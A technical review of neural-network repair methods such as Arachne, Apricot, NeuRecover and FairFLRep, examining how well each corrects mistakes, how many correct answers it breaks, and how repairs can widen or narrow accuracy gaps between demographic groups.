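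Repeated repairs can reduce a network's overall accuracy. Arachne tried to correct 20 mistakes one after another in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, keeping each successful patch before attempting the next. It repaired 15 of them, and accuracy on unseen pictures fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. The effects of individual patches varied. One that corrected a horse classified as a car raised accuracy by 0.28 percentage points, while one that corrected a deer classified as a bird lowered it by 0.64.

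In 2022, Sohn and colleagues tested how well a patch for one type of mistake carries over to new inputs. On CIFAR-10, patches corrected 83% of the cats classified as dogs in the half of the test set that guided the repair, and 71% in the other half. For shirts classified as T-shirts, the rates were 75% and 59%. Results for traffic signs were erratic because each type of mistake had at most about 17 examples. One traffic-sign patch slightly increased the number of mistakes of the type it targeted.

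Arachne does much worse when the mistakes are mixed. In the earlier test with a random tenth of the network's mistakes, the patches corrected only 7.4% of all its mistakes on CIFAR-10, 4.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 6.9% on traffic signs. The team attributes this to different mistakes needing different changes, which divides the repair effort.

### Arachne and Apricot

Apricot, another repair tool from 2019, relies on further training. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), Apricot trains several copies of a network on different parts of the training data. When the network gets an input wrong, Apricot moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that got it right and away from those of the copies that got it wrong. It then trains the adjusted network further.

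Sohn and colleagues compared the tools on the three most common types of mistake made by each of five image classifiers. On average, Arachne corrected 61.3% of unseen mistakes of the targeted type, while Apricot corrected 10.2%. Apricot also took 9 to 86 times as long.

The comparison favors Arachne in several ways. Apricot aims to raise overall accuracy, so the team had to adapt it to target one type of mistake. Because Apricot was so slow, they also cut its additional training from 20 passes through the data to five and stopped it early when it made no progress. On two of the five networks, the adapted Apricot changed nothing. Arachne's own corrections lowered test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases. The average drop over all 15 was 0.8 points, and the largest was 2.4. On the only CIFAR-10 network where Apricot corrected any of the targeted mistakes, it raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 points.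 On the clothing and traffic-sign networks, where the team found that the two tools performed similarly on most of the targeted mistakes, Apricot lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

An independent comparison shows that results depend heavily on the goal of the repair. You et al. tested 16 repair methods on five image datasets, using the same data split for each method and measuring mistakes of every type. Apricot ranked significantly above Arachne in both accuracy and the share of mistakes corrected, though it broke more correct answers. Apricot was also riskier, since it cut accuracy by more than 10% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

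Arachne barely changed accuracy in these tests, but it corrected few mistakes, and a smaller share of them on larger networks. It fixed 12.7% of the mistakes made by an 8-layer digit classifier, 5.4% for a 42-layer CIFAR-10 network, and 0.3% for a 249-layer ImageNet network. The datasets also differed, so size may not be the only reason. Still, You and colleagues found that repair methods in general worked less well on more complex networks.

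Arachne can also repair networks that process text. Sohn and colleagues tried it on an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, which they used to label tweets about US airlines as positive, negative or neutral. It labeled 76% of test tweets correctly. Its most common mistake was to label a negative tweet neutral, which could cause an airline to miss a complaint. Arachne reduced these mistakes both in the tweets that guided the repair and in unseen ones.

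The airline dataset includes the human labellers' confidence, which was higher for the tweets Arachne corrected than for those it failed to correct. The team conclude that the repair fixes clear mistakes and leaves ambiguous ones. That is encouraging, but the test covers one network and one type of mistake, and the team don't report how many of the network's correct labels the patches made wrong.

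### NeuRecover and the training history

For many companies, breaking a correct answer is worse than leaving an old mistake. Engineers may have checked each known failure for safety, and they have to check again if a patch creates new ones. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) built a tool called *NEURECOVER* to limit such regressions.

NeuRecover uses copies of the network saved during training. It compares the final network with the one from an earlier pass through the training data and finds two sets of inputs: those that went from right to wrong, and those that went from wrong to right. It then selects weights that meet three conditions:

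- they changed a lot between the two copies
- they have a high gradient loss and a high forward impact on inputs that went from right to wrong
- they don't have both a high gradient loss and a high forward impact on inputs that went from wrong to right

The idea is that a mistake the network once avoided should be fairly easy to correct, and that it is best not to change the weights that produced recent improvements.

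NeuRecover then searches with particle swarm optimisation, but its fitness function uses the shares of inputs corrected and preserved instead of their numbers, so the balance between the two doesn't depend on how many inputs of each kind the developer supplies. A factor called alpha multiplies the positive inputs' part of the score, so raising it makes NeuRecover more cautious, whereas raising Arachne's alpha makes Arachne more aggressive. For its positive inputs, NeuRecover uses those the network answers correctly but with the largest errors, because these answers are the closest to becoming wrong.

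Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with their own implementation of the 2019 Arachne and with retraining on additional data. The table shows results for one type of mistake per dataset: cats classified as dogs on CIFAR-10 and shirts classified as T-shirts on Fashion-MNIST. Each cell gives the repair rate for that mistake, followed by the break rate over all classes.

| Dataset and network | NeuRecover | Arachne (2019) | Retraining |
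|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% / 1.8% | 37.6% / 6.5% | 35.9% / 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6% / 0.5% | 33.2% / 3.7% | 17.3% / 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 5.9% / 2.0% | 49.4% / 23.7% | 9.4% / 8.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 layers | 8.2% / 0.5% | 19.1% / 2.9% | 22.5% / 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 2.0% / 0.3% | 9.5% / 0.7% | 15.3% / 2.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 2.0% / 0.2% | 70.3% / 15.7% | 9.2% / 2.3% |

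NeuRecover broke far fewer correct answers than Arachne, but much of the difference came from correcting fewer mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, for example, it broke about an eighth as many answers and corrected about a seventh as many mistakes, so the two methods broke almost the same number of answers per mistake corrected. NeuRecover's ratio was clearly better in some of the other cases, such as Fashion-MNIST with VGG19.

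The training history may not be the main reason for the lower break rates either. Tokui and colleagues tested their changes to Arachne separately and found that the new fitness function mattered most. With NeuRecover's choice of weights, accuracy fell by as much as 11.9 points using Arachne's 2019 fitness function, but by at most 2.1 points using the new one. Removing the protection for recently improved inputs raised the break rate in seven of nine cases and lowered it in the other two.

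You et al. found no such advantage for NeuRecover. In their tests it broke significantly more correct answers than Arachne, while the two corrected similar shares of mistakes. The comparison is uneven, because NeuRecover failed on one of the five datasets and couldn't run on another for lack of saved copies. But it suggests the original results depend on the set-up, which used networks trained for only five or ten passes and an older version of Arachne.

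### Can a repair break nothing?

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to avoid regressions altogether. They worked at Fujitsu with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. Nobody had saved copies of the network during training, so they used a simplified version of NeuRecover that doesn't need them. Half of its starting candidates are the original weights, which makes the search less likely to do damage. One setting also gives a patch a fitness of zero if it breaks any positive input.

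Of 66 combinations of settings, each run ten times, some produced patches that broke no correct answers of the targeted kind in the test data. But the patches that did this on both training and test data corrected very few mistakes, often none or one, and some barely changed the weights.

When the team doubled the number of positive inputs from 500 to 1,000, the patches broke more test pictures. They attribute this to the fitness function, which multiplies alpha by the share of positive inputs that a patch preserves. When alpha is 6, breaking one input lowers the fitness score by 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012 with the smaller set but only 0.006 with the larger one. A developer who adds positive inputs for safety would have to raise alpha as well.

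Nakagawa and colleagues also warn that the search favours mistakes that are easy to fix or that have many similar examples, because the fitness function gives every correction the same value. Rare and difficult cases tend to go unrepaired, even if they matter most to the user.

### Predicting the damage

A developer might prefer to know in advance which answers a repair will break. In 2023, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, tried to predict this from the original network's output. They used Arachne to make nine patches, for three types of mistake on each of three image datasets, and recorded which inputs each patch corrected or broke. Then they trained simple classifiers on four measures of the network's confidence in each input:

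- the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes
- the gap between its two highest probabilities
- the probability it gave the correct class
- the loss

Breaks were easier to predict than corrections, with an average AUC of 0.931 compared with 0.768, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patches tended to break correct answers that the network had given with low confidence, and they seldom corrected high-confidence mistakes. Both results make sense, since a small change in the weights is most likely to flip a close decision.

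The classifiers would be less useful in practice than in testing. Ishimoto and colleagues tested them on equal numbers of broken and unbroken inputs, but a real patch breaks only a small share. At the reported rates, the classifiers catch about 91% of breaks and wrongly flag about 16% of unbroken inputs. If a patch for the lending model broke 26 of its 880 correct decisions, they would flag about 24 of the broken decisions and 137 of the unbroken ones, so only about 15% of the warnings would be right. The classifiers also learned from inputs that Arachne had already corrected or broken, so someone has to run repairs before training them.

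None of these attempts to limit side effects checks for damage by demographic group. Tokui and colleagues count broken inputs by class, and Nakagawa and colleagues look at kinds of car picture, such as those with a partly hidden car. Ishimoto and colleagues leave the fairness of corrections and breaks to future work. Their datasets contain clothing, animals, vehicles and traffic signs, so they had no groups of people to compare.

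Counting breaks by class shows harm to a group only when the classes are the groups, as in a gender classifier. In the lending model, the count would show how many qualified applicants the model newly refused after a patch, but not how many of them belonged to the minority.

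## Why can a repair that raises accuracy widen the gap between groups?

A repair raises accuracy when it corrects more decisions than it breaks, regardless of whom those decisions affect. If most of the corrections go to one group and most of the new errors to another, the model can become more accurate overall but less accurate for the second group. Two hypothetical patches for the lending model illustrate this.

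Patch A corrects 30 of the 80 mistakes about majority applicants: 15 wrong refusals and 15 wrong approvals. It also makes the model refuse 10 qualified minority applicants whom it used to approve. Patch B corrects 6 mistakes about majority applicants (3 of each kind) and 12 about minority applicants (6 of each kind), and it introduces no new ones.

| | Original | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
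| Overall accuracy | 88% | 90% | 89.8% |
| Majority accuracy | 90% | 93.75% | 90.75% |
| Minority accuracy | 80% | 75% | 86% |
| Accuracy gap | 10 points | 18.75 points | 4.75 points |
| True-positive-rate gap | 10 points | 23.75 points | 4.75 points |
| False-positive-rate gap | 10 points | 13.75 points | 4.75 points |
| DI | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose A, because it classifies two more applicants in 1,000 correctly. The model would refuse 30% of qualified minority applicants, compared with 14% under B. The four-fifths rule would not flag the problem, because a DI of 0.9 is above the threshold.

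Arachne's search, which multiplies the score for corrections by alpha, would also rank A higher. Without the partial credit that Arachne gives for wrong answers, A gains 30 × alpha − 10 and B gains 18 × alpha, so A scores higher whenever alpha exceeds about 0.83. Sohn and colleagues set alpha to 10, 2 and 1, all above that threshold. If every wrong answer earned the same partial credit, both gains would shrink by the same proportion and the threshold would not change. In practice the credit varies, so the threshold could move either way.

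A and B are almost equally accurate, but they disagree about at least 46 applicants. These include 22 of the 200 in the minority (11%) and at least 24 of the 800 in the majority (3%). *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that switching between real models of nearly equal accuracy also tended to change decisions for a much larger share of people than the difference in error would suggest. That share differed between groups when the model's predicted probabilities were distributed differently across them.

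### When accuracy repair should narrow the gap

Patch A is not what one would expect by default. Suppose a patch has the same repair rate, r, in both groups and the same break rate, b. The minority has more mistakes per person to correct and fewer right answers to break, so it benefits more. The accuracy gap becomes

new gap = 10 × (1 − r − b) percentage points.

With a repair rate of 20% and a break rate of 2%, the gap falls from 10 points to 7.8, and overall accuracy rises to 88.6%.

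The gap can widen only if the repair rate or the break rate differs between the groups. If a patch breaks nothing, the gap widens only when the majority's repair rate is more than twice the minority's. Breaks in the minority make widening easier, because each one lowers that group's accuracy by half a point, while a break in the majority lowers that group's accuracy by only an eighth of a point. Patch A has a repair rate of 37.5% in the majority and zero in the minority, and all its breaks are in the minority.

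Accuracy repair should therefore help fairness when most of the correctable mistakes concern the disadvantaged group. For example, the model might reject qualified minority applicants mainly because they have short credit histories. Arachne works best on mistakes of a single type, so it might correct many of these together. But if the majority's mistakes were alike and the minority's were varied, Arachne would favour the majority. Ishimoto and colleagues also found that patches seldom correct mistakes the network made with high confidence, so a group with mostly high-confidence mistakes would get fewer corrections.

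### Counting decisions without counting groups

Several features of search-based repair could make the rates unequal. The explanations below come from the formulas and the lending model, and no published study appears to have isolated any of them in search-based repair. Openja and colleagues found that Arachne sometimes left a model less fair than before, which they think is likely due to its focus on accuracy. Their experiments can't separate the possible causes, because when they replaced Arachne's fitness function with one based on fairness, they removed alpha and added comparisons between groups at the same time.

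One cause is that the fitness function, like localisation, counts inputs regardless of group. Counting each minority applicant four times would give both groups equal total weight. A would then gain 30 × alpha − 40 and B 54 × alpha, so B would have the higher fitness for every positive alpha.

Even a tool that can target unfairness may check accuracy only for the whole population. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a repair as successful if the measure of the targeted problem falls below a threshold and overall accuracy drops by no more than a set tolerance. They measure unfairness by how much the distribution of predictions differs between groups. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a patch for the lending model could wrongly refuse 10 more qualified minority applicants and wrongly approve 10 more unqualified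 ones. Minority accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%, but the patch would meet both conditions because approval rates would still be equal and the drop in overall accuracy would be within the tolerance.

A high alpha is a separate problem. When alpha is 1 and the search counts whole points, it ranks patches by their number of correct decisions, and A already beats B. Raising alpha lets A win even if it breaks many more correct decisions. The table shows how many correct minority decisions A could break and still outrank B.

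| Alpha | Most minority decisions A could break | Resulting overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 160 | 89.9% |
| 2 | 23 of 160 | 88.7% |
| 10 | 119 of 160 | 79.1% |

A high alpha allows the repair to turn some correct decisions into wrong ones. Minority applicants will suffer more of these new errors if the model is less sure of its correct decisions about them, although a high alpha doesn't by itself direct the errors towards them.

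### Weights that groups share

A network uses the same weights for everyone, so a change that corrects decisions about one group also affects the other. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived a limit on how much a change in the weights can increase a group's average loss:

added loss ≤ G × d + ½ × C × d² + a remainder of order d³.

Here d is the size of the weight change, G is the size of the gradient of the group's loss, and C is the largest curvature of that loss, meaning how quickly the gradient can change. For the same weight change, the loss can rise more for a group with a larger gradient or curvature.

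Tran and colleagues derived this formula for pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights. The proof relies on a standard approximation of the loss near its current value rather than on anything specific to pruning, so it also applies to a repair patch. The approximation is accurate only if the patch is small. The formula gives an upper limit, so a group with a large gradient may lose nothing if the patch moves the weights in a direction that favors that group.

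Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. With two groups, the reason is simple. If training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the overall gradient is zero, so the two groups' gradients must cancel when weighted by group size. In the lending model, with 80% of applicants in the majority and 20% in the minority,

0.8 × majority gradient + 0.2 × minority gradient = 0.

The minority's gradient is therefore four times as large as the majority's and points the opposite way. A tiny change that lowers the majority's average loss by 0.01 raises the minority's by about 0.04. The same cancellation holds for each weight separately, so choosing different weights to change would not avoid the conflict.

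This result is exact only for very small changes, on the training data, at a true minimum. Repair uses other data and makes changes large enough to reverse decisions, so some patches can help both groups, as patch B does. With three or more groups, the smallest group need not have the largest gradient, although Tran and colleagues found that trend among five ethnic groups in a set of face photographs.

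The curvature term depends partly on how close a group's predictions are to the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues show that, for a model with two possible answers, each prediction contributes in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, meaning both answers are equally likely, and 0.09 for a more confident prediction of 0.9. A group with many predictions near 0.5 is therefore more exposed to changes in the weights, which fits the finding that low-confidence answers break most easily.

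Changing a model for one group at a time avoids much of this conflict. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) describes a system that adds improvements for particular subgroups and checks each one before accepting it. In its experiments, test error never rose overall or for any subgroup once the system had introduced that subgroup, largely because the check uses the test data to enforce this. A patch to shared weights can change predictions for any group, so a developer would have to measure its effect on all of them.

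### Small groups and one-sided repairs

A small group also provides less evidence of damage. Suppose the repair uses data from the lending model's 1,000 applicants, and a certain patch would break 1% of correct decisions in each group over the long run. The chance that it breaks none of the minority's 160 positive inputs is about 20%, compared with less than 0.1% for the majority's 720. Arachne's search tends to select patches whose damage doesn't show up in the repair data, and this hidden damage is more likely to affect the minority.

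The nearest measurements are Sohn and colleagues' erratic results for traffic signs, which concern rare types of mistake rather than small groups of people. Over the ten most common types of mistake, the repair rate on unseen images averaged 137% of the rate on the images that guided the repair, with a standard deviation of 163 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which had more examples of each type, the average was 88% and the standard deviation 18 points. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

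A repair that uses only the minority's mistakes as negative inputs may overcorrect. Suppose a patch corrects 36 of the 40 minority mistakes but breaks 32 correct majority decisions. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 88.4%, but minority accuracy is now 98% and majority accuracy 86%. A 10-point gap in the majority's favour has become a 12-point gap in the minority's favour.

That example requires the patch to correct nearly all the minority's mistakes. A reversal is easier when the groups are of similar size, because the targeted group then has more mistakes to correct. With 500 people in each group and the same starting accuracies, a patch could correct 60 of the 100 mistakes in the less accurate group and break 45 correct decisions in the other. This would put the first group 11 points ahead and raise overall accuracy from 85% to 86.5%. Openja and colleagues allow for reversals in FairFLRep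 by checking again which group is disadvantaged for each candidate patch.

### Approval rates can tell a different story

Approval rates may not show the effects of a patch, just as they do not show the original model's unequal error rates. If patch A reversed five correct approvals and five correct refusals in the minority, instead of ten correct approvals, the accuracy gap would still grow to 18.75 points, but DI would stay at 1.

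The measures can also move in opposite directions when the groups differ in how many people qualify. Suppose only 60 of the 200 minority applicants were qualified, and the model still made the wrong decision for 20% of both the qualified and the unqualified ones. It would approve 76 of the 200, or 38%, compared with 50% of the majority, for a DI of 0.76. A perfect repair would approve only the 60 qualified minority applicants and the 400 qualified majority applicants, which would eliminate all the error gaps but lower DI to 0.6.

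### What pruning studies have measured

Researchers have studied how pruning affects different groups more closely than they have studied how repair does. Like repair, pruning changes a trained network's weights, and developers usually judge the result by its overall accuracy.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning half the weights raised average accuracy slightly, from 94.73% to 94.81%, but for 638 images it changed the most common prediction among 30 networks. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy to 93.39% and raised the false-positive rate (the share of people without blond hair labelled blond) by about 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to the original rates. Hooker and colleagues link the difference to the rarity of blond men in the training data,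 where they made up 0.85% of the images, compared with 14% for blond women.

These relative increases make the change look more unequal than it was. Men's false-positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. The accuracy gap widened from 4.8 to about 6 percentage points, but on that measure women had more errors.

Tran and colleagues pruned a network that classifies faces by ethnicity. Accuracy for White faces, which made up 42% of the data, barely changed and even rose at high levels of pruning. For the category "Others", with 7% of the data, accuracy started lower and dropped sharply. This fits their theory about small groups. However, the ethnic groups were also the classes that the network had to predict, so the pruned network may just have become more likely to choose common classes.

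The closest parallel to patch A comes from speech recognition. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed the top two of 32 layers from a system's audio encoder, then retrained the component that connects it to a language model. The word error rate, roughly the number of transcription errors per 100 words, fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, the only ethnic group for whom it rose significantly. Black speakers already had the highest error rate and were the largest group in the test data, with about 30% of the recordings. An overall average can therefore hide harm even to a large group.

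Pruning does not always widen gaps. When Kolluri and colleagues removed more layers, the gaps by ethnicity and gender grew, but the gap by age narrowed and the gap by socioeconomic status stayed about the same. Accent gaps in a second dataset did not clearly widen. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) studied image classifiers with between 80% and 99.5% of their weights removed. According to Kolluri and colleagues' summary of its results, moderate pruning need not increase bias, but disparities appear for some protected attributes at high levels of pruning.

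Pruning usually changes far more of a network than repair does, and it doesn't test thousands of candidate patches to see whether they break answers, so the size of its effects may tell us little about repair. Kolluri and colleagues also tested something closer to repair, using a method called LoRA to train a small set of additional weights to improve accuracy. This lowered the error rate for every group, but it increased the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to Asian speakers' at every level of pruning. A ratio can rise even while the gap in percentage points shrinks. For example, if error rates fell from 28% and 14% to 21% and 10%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.1 but the gap would fall from 14 points to 11.

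## What happened when repairs were measured group by group?

Both main studies measured how Arachne's repairs affect different groups of people. Sohn and colleagues found that Arachne roughly halved the accuracy gap between women and men in a gender classifier, but mostly by making it less accurate for men. Openja and colleagues tried Arachne on many more models and found that it sometimes made them less fair. Their evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments they ran.

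### The repaired gender classifier

The 2022 version of the Arachne paper includes one repair of a fairness problem. Earlier research had found that commercial face-analysis services classified one gender less accurately than the other, and Sohn and colleagues recreated this problem in their own model. They fine-tuned VGG, a pretrained image network, to classify portraits from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) as male or female. The dataset has 13,233 portraits, with about ten of men for every three of women, and the team set aside a tenth of them for testing.

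On the training images, the network was almost equally accurate for both groups, at 99.9% for men and 98.9% for women. On the test images, which showed unfamiliar faces, it got 98.2% of the men right but only 86.9% of the women. The wider gap on unfamiliar faces makes sense for a network trained on far fewer women than men.

The team used half of the test images to guide the repair. The negative inputs were the 18 images of women in that half that the network had classified as men, and the positive inputs were all the images it had classified correctly. Images of men that it had classified as women were in neither set. The team set alpha to 2, so correcting a mistake counted twice as much as preserving a correct answer. They ran the repair 30 times. The table gives the average result on test images.

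| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy for men | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy gap | 11.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Overall accuracy | 96.2% | about 93.3% |

The last figure is an estimate, because Sohn and colleagues don't report overall accuracy after the repair. Their figures from before the repair imply that women made up about 18% of the test images. Combining that share with the error rates after the repair gives an overall accuracy of about 93.3%.

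About 70% of the narrowing in the accuracy gap between men and women came from lower accuracy for men. In every 1,000 test images, mistakes about women fell from about 24 to 21, while mistakes about men rose from about 14 to 46. Because the test set had far fewer women than men, the network was still twice as likely to misclassify a woman as it was to misclassify a man.

The gain for women is also very small. The half of the test set that the team kept for evaluation has about 660 images, perhaps 120 of them showing women, so a fall in the error rate from 13.1% to 11.5% means about two fewer errors. Repeating the repair 30 times shows how much the search varies, but the test still has only those few images of women. The loss for men, about 20 more errors in 540 images, is harder to attribute to chance.

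Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In their introduction, Sohn and colleagues mention only the improvement for women and give women's accuracy after repair as 88.8%, but the error rate in their results implies 88.5%. They also give two figures for men's error rate before the repair, 1.76% and 2.7%. The lower figure fits their statement that women's error rate was eight times as high as men's. If the higher figure is right, overall accuracy fell by about two points instead of nearly three, but the gap between men and women still narrowed mostly because men's accuracy fell.

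Whether the repair succeeded depends on why the gap matters. Sohn and colleagues argue that a developer may need to rebalance a model quickly even if overall accuracy suffers. Someone who objects to unequal error rates as such could accept that argument, since the gap shrank by half. But someone mainly concerned about the women the model misclassifies would see little benefit, because the repair reduced mistakes about women by only an eighth and added about ten mistakes about men for each mistake about women it removed.

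The losses for men are expected given the earlier experiments with cats and dogs, where correcting one class damaged performance on the other. When a two-class gender classifier misclassifies a woman, it labels her male. A patch that makes the network more likely to output "female" corrects some of those mistakes but also mislabels some men.

A developer could get a similar effect without changing any weights. The network normally predicts "female" when it gives that class a probability above 0.5. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4, for example, would also correct the labels of some women and mislabel some men. Sohn and colleagues didn't compare Arachne with a change of cutoff, so their result doesn't show that searching for new weights gives a better trade-off between the groups than changing the cutoff.

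### Twenty-one experiments on faces and tables

Openja and colleagues ran a much larger study to test FairFLRep, their own repair method. They trained VGG16, a large image classifier, and LeNet-5, a much smaller one with seven layers, on each of four sets of face photographs. They also trained a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN) on each of four tables of personal records. This gave them 12 models, which they used in 21 experiments.

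| Data | Prediction | Protected attribute | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, FairFace, LFW, CelebA | Gender | Gender | 8 |
| UTKFace, FairFace | Gender | Race | 4 |
| CelebA | Gender | Age | 2 |
| Student, COMPAS, Adult, MEPS | Depends on the table | Gender | 4 |
| COMPAS, Adult, MEPS | Depends on the table | Race | 3 |

The Student table holds the school records of Portuguese pupils, and the model predicts whether each pupil passes. COMPAS covers more than 10,000 criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. Adult is about whether a person has a high income, and MEPS is about the use of medical care. For the face experiments on race, the team kept only the pictures labelled Black or white. For age, they used CelebA's own labels, "young" and "not young".

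A 1D CNN is an unusual choice for the tables because it combines neighbouring columns, as an image network combines neighbouring pixels, even though the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. Results from these models may not carry over to the fully connected networks that developers often use for such data.

The team ran each experiment 30 times because the search is random. They scored the repaired models on test data using the four group measures introduced earlier: SPD, DI (as its distance from 1), the true-positive-rate gap and the false-positive-rate gap. For all four, a lower score means a smaller gap. They also recorded accuracy overall and for each group.

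The 30 runs repeat the repair but not the training. For example, the FairFace results for LeNet-5 come from 30 attempts to repair the same model. A second LeNet-5 trained from different random starting weights might have had different gaps between groups and responded differently to repair.

The study compares FairFLRep with Arachne, two hybrids that combine other localisation methods with FairFLRep's search, and, on the tabular datasets only, a form of retraining. Arachne and retraining are the relevant methods here because neither was designed to optimise a group measure.

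### Arachne compared with the unrepaired models

Arachne made some models fairer and others less fair. This table summarises how Openja and colleagues describe the results.

| Data | Protected attribute | After repair with Arachne |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Gender | Less fair in some cases, especially LeNet-5 on FairFace and CelebA |
| Faces | Race | Slightly fairer |
| Faces | Age | Less fair |
| Tables | Gender | Slightly fairer on some measures, such as SPD on MEPS, but less fair on others |
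| Tables | Race | Less fair on some measures on COMPAS and MEPS |

The results for CelebA are less clear than they appear in the table. Where gender was the protected attribute, the team list DI among the measures that got worse, but then describe Arachne as doing relatively well on DI and SPD. The clearest losses on CelebA are therefore in the two error-rate gaps. For age, they report a limited improvement on all the face datasets, but a paragraph later they say the repaired model was less fair than the original.

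The team report numerical fairness scores for Arachne only on FairFace. Some repaired models had a DI that differed from 1 by 0.24 to 0.4, so one group's rate was only 60% to 76% of the other's. This fails the four-fifths rule, which allows a difference of 0.2. But the team don't give the unrepaired models' DI alongside these figures, so the figures alone don't show whether the repair caused or worsened the disparity.

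For everything else, readers have to compare Arachne with the original models by eye, using plots that show each original model as a grey bar beside the spread of scores from the 30 repairs. The significance tests compare FairFLRep with the other methods, and none compares Arachne with an unrepaired model. Twenty-one experiments with four measures each give 84 comparisons with the originals, and some scores would probably get worse by chance with any method. The team discuss examples but don't count how many scores got better or worse.

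Models that were fair to begin with are especially likely to become less fair after repair. If a model has a gap of one percentage point between groups and a patch shifts it by three points, the new gap will be either four points in the same direction or two points in the opposite direction, both wider than before. Openja and colleagues note that the original CelebA models were already relatively fair, so even a repair with no tendency to favour either group could have made their fairness scores worse.

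The team offers Arachne's focus on accuracy as an explanation but didn't test it. They also take the losses on COMPAS and MEPS as a sign that Arachne can reduce fairness under distribution shift, when new data differ systematically from the data used to build the model. But the experiments they describe don't introduce such a shift.

### Higher accuracy and wider gaps

The results for accuracy by group address more directly whether a repair can raise accuracy while widening a gap. On the face datasets, most of the original models were more accurate for one gender than the other. Openja and colleagues report that large differences remained on most datasets after repair with Arachne, even though overall accuracy rose in some cases. This shows that Arachne often failed to close the gap, but not that it widened it.

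Their finding is stronger on tabular data. Arachne improved overall accuracy, but on most datasets it often created or widened gaps between groups. This is the closest published result to the hypothetical patch A, which made the lending model more accurate while harming the minority. The team suggest that the overall gains may come with losses for minority groups in particular.

However, the gap between groups can widen even when the model becomes more accurate for both. If accuracy rose from 80% to 82% for women and from 84% to 88% for men, the gap would grow from four points to six. Patch A, by contrast, made the model less accurate for the minority. Readers need each group's accuracy before and after the repair to tell these outcomes apart, but for the results in the tables, the team give those values only in plots.

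Retraining produced the same pattern. Openja and colleagues used a tool called LIMI to search for discriminatory cases, which are realistic inputs for which a model's decision depends on the protected attribute. LIMI uses a second model to generate artificial records that resemble real ones, then searches among them near the boundary between the two possible decisions. The team added a random selection of these cases to the training data, equal to 30% of its original size, and retrained each model on the combined set. LIMI found no such cases for the Student table, so the comparison covers six of the seven tabular experiments.

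The retrained models were also more accurate overall, but their gaps between groups were often wider, which is surprising because the retraining data was chosen to expose discrimination. One possible reason is that LIMI looks for unfairness to individuals, and a model can treat similar people more alike without becoming equally accurate for each group. LIMI's creators had reported that this kind of retraining improved scores on both individual measures and group measures, including SPD, but in the newer study its effect on the group measures was inconsistent.

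The LIMI result suggests that the problem isn't limited to search-based repair, since retraining involves no localisation and can change every weight. But it doesn't show that the generated cases caused the wider gaps. The comparison doesn't include a model retrained on the original data alone, so the extra training itself may have raised accuracy and changed the gaps.

### When gender is both the label and the protected attribute

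In eight of the 21 experiments, the model predicts gender and the study also compares its results by gender. The fairness measures break down in this case. Suppose that "male" is the positive prediction, as in the examples that Openja and colleagues give, with women as the disadvantaged group. A perfect classifier labels none of the women and all of the men male, so

SPD = 0 − 1 = −1 and DI = 0 ÷ 1 = 0.

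These are the worst possible scores. A classifier that ignored the photographs and guessed would get about the best ones, an SPD of about 0 and a DI of about 1. The error-rate gaps cannot be calculated, because each needs a rate that is undefined for one of the groups. No one in the group of women is truly male, so their true-positive rate is 0 ÷ 0, and the false-positive rate for men is undefined because no one in their group is truly female.

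The LFW repair shows how misleading SPD can be. Before the repair, Sohn and colleagues' network labelled 13.1% of women and 98.2% of men male, for an SPD of −85.1 percentage points. Afterwards the figures were 11.5% and 94.4%, for an SPD of −82.9 points. SPD moved closer to parity only because the network mislabelled more men, while the improvement for women moved it further from parity.

Openja and colleagues don't give a separate formula for this case, but their results suggest that they computed something else. If they had used the printed formula, a good DI would require a very poor classifier. Let d be the distance of DI from 1, and m the share of men whom the model labels male. The model then labels (1 − d) × m of the women male, and the average of the two groups' accuracies is

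[m + 1 − (1 − d) × m] ÷ 2 = (1 + d × m) ÷ 2.

Since m is at most 1, this average cannot exceed (1 + d) ÷ 2. A model that met the four-fifths rule would have d no greater than 0.2, and so an average accuracy of at most 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The repaired FairFace models had d between 0.24 and 0.4, so their average accuracy could reach at most 62% to 70%.

The team also give an example of a much smaller gap between the genders, a VGG16 model that was 70% accurate for women and 72% accurate for men after repair with FairFLRep. This model labels 30% of women and 72% of men male. By the printed formula, its DI is therefore 0.58 away from 1, which makes it far less fair than the FairFace models they criticise.

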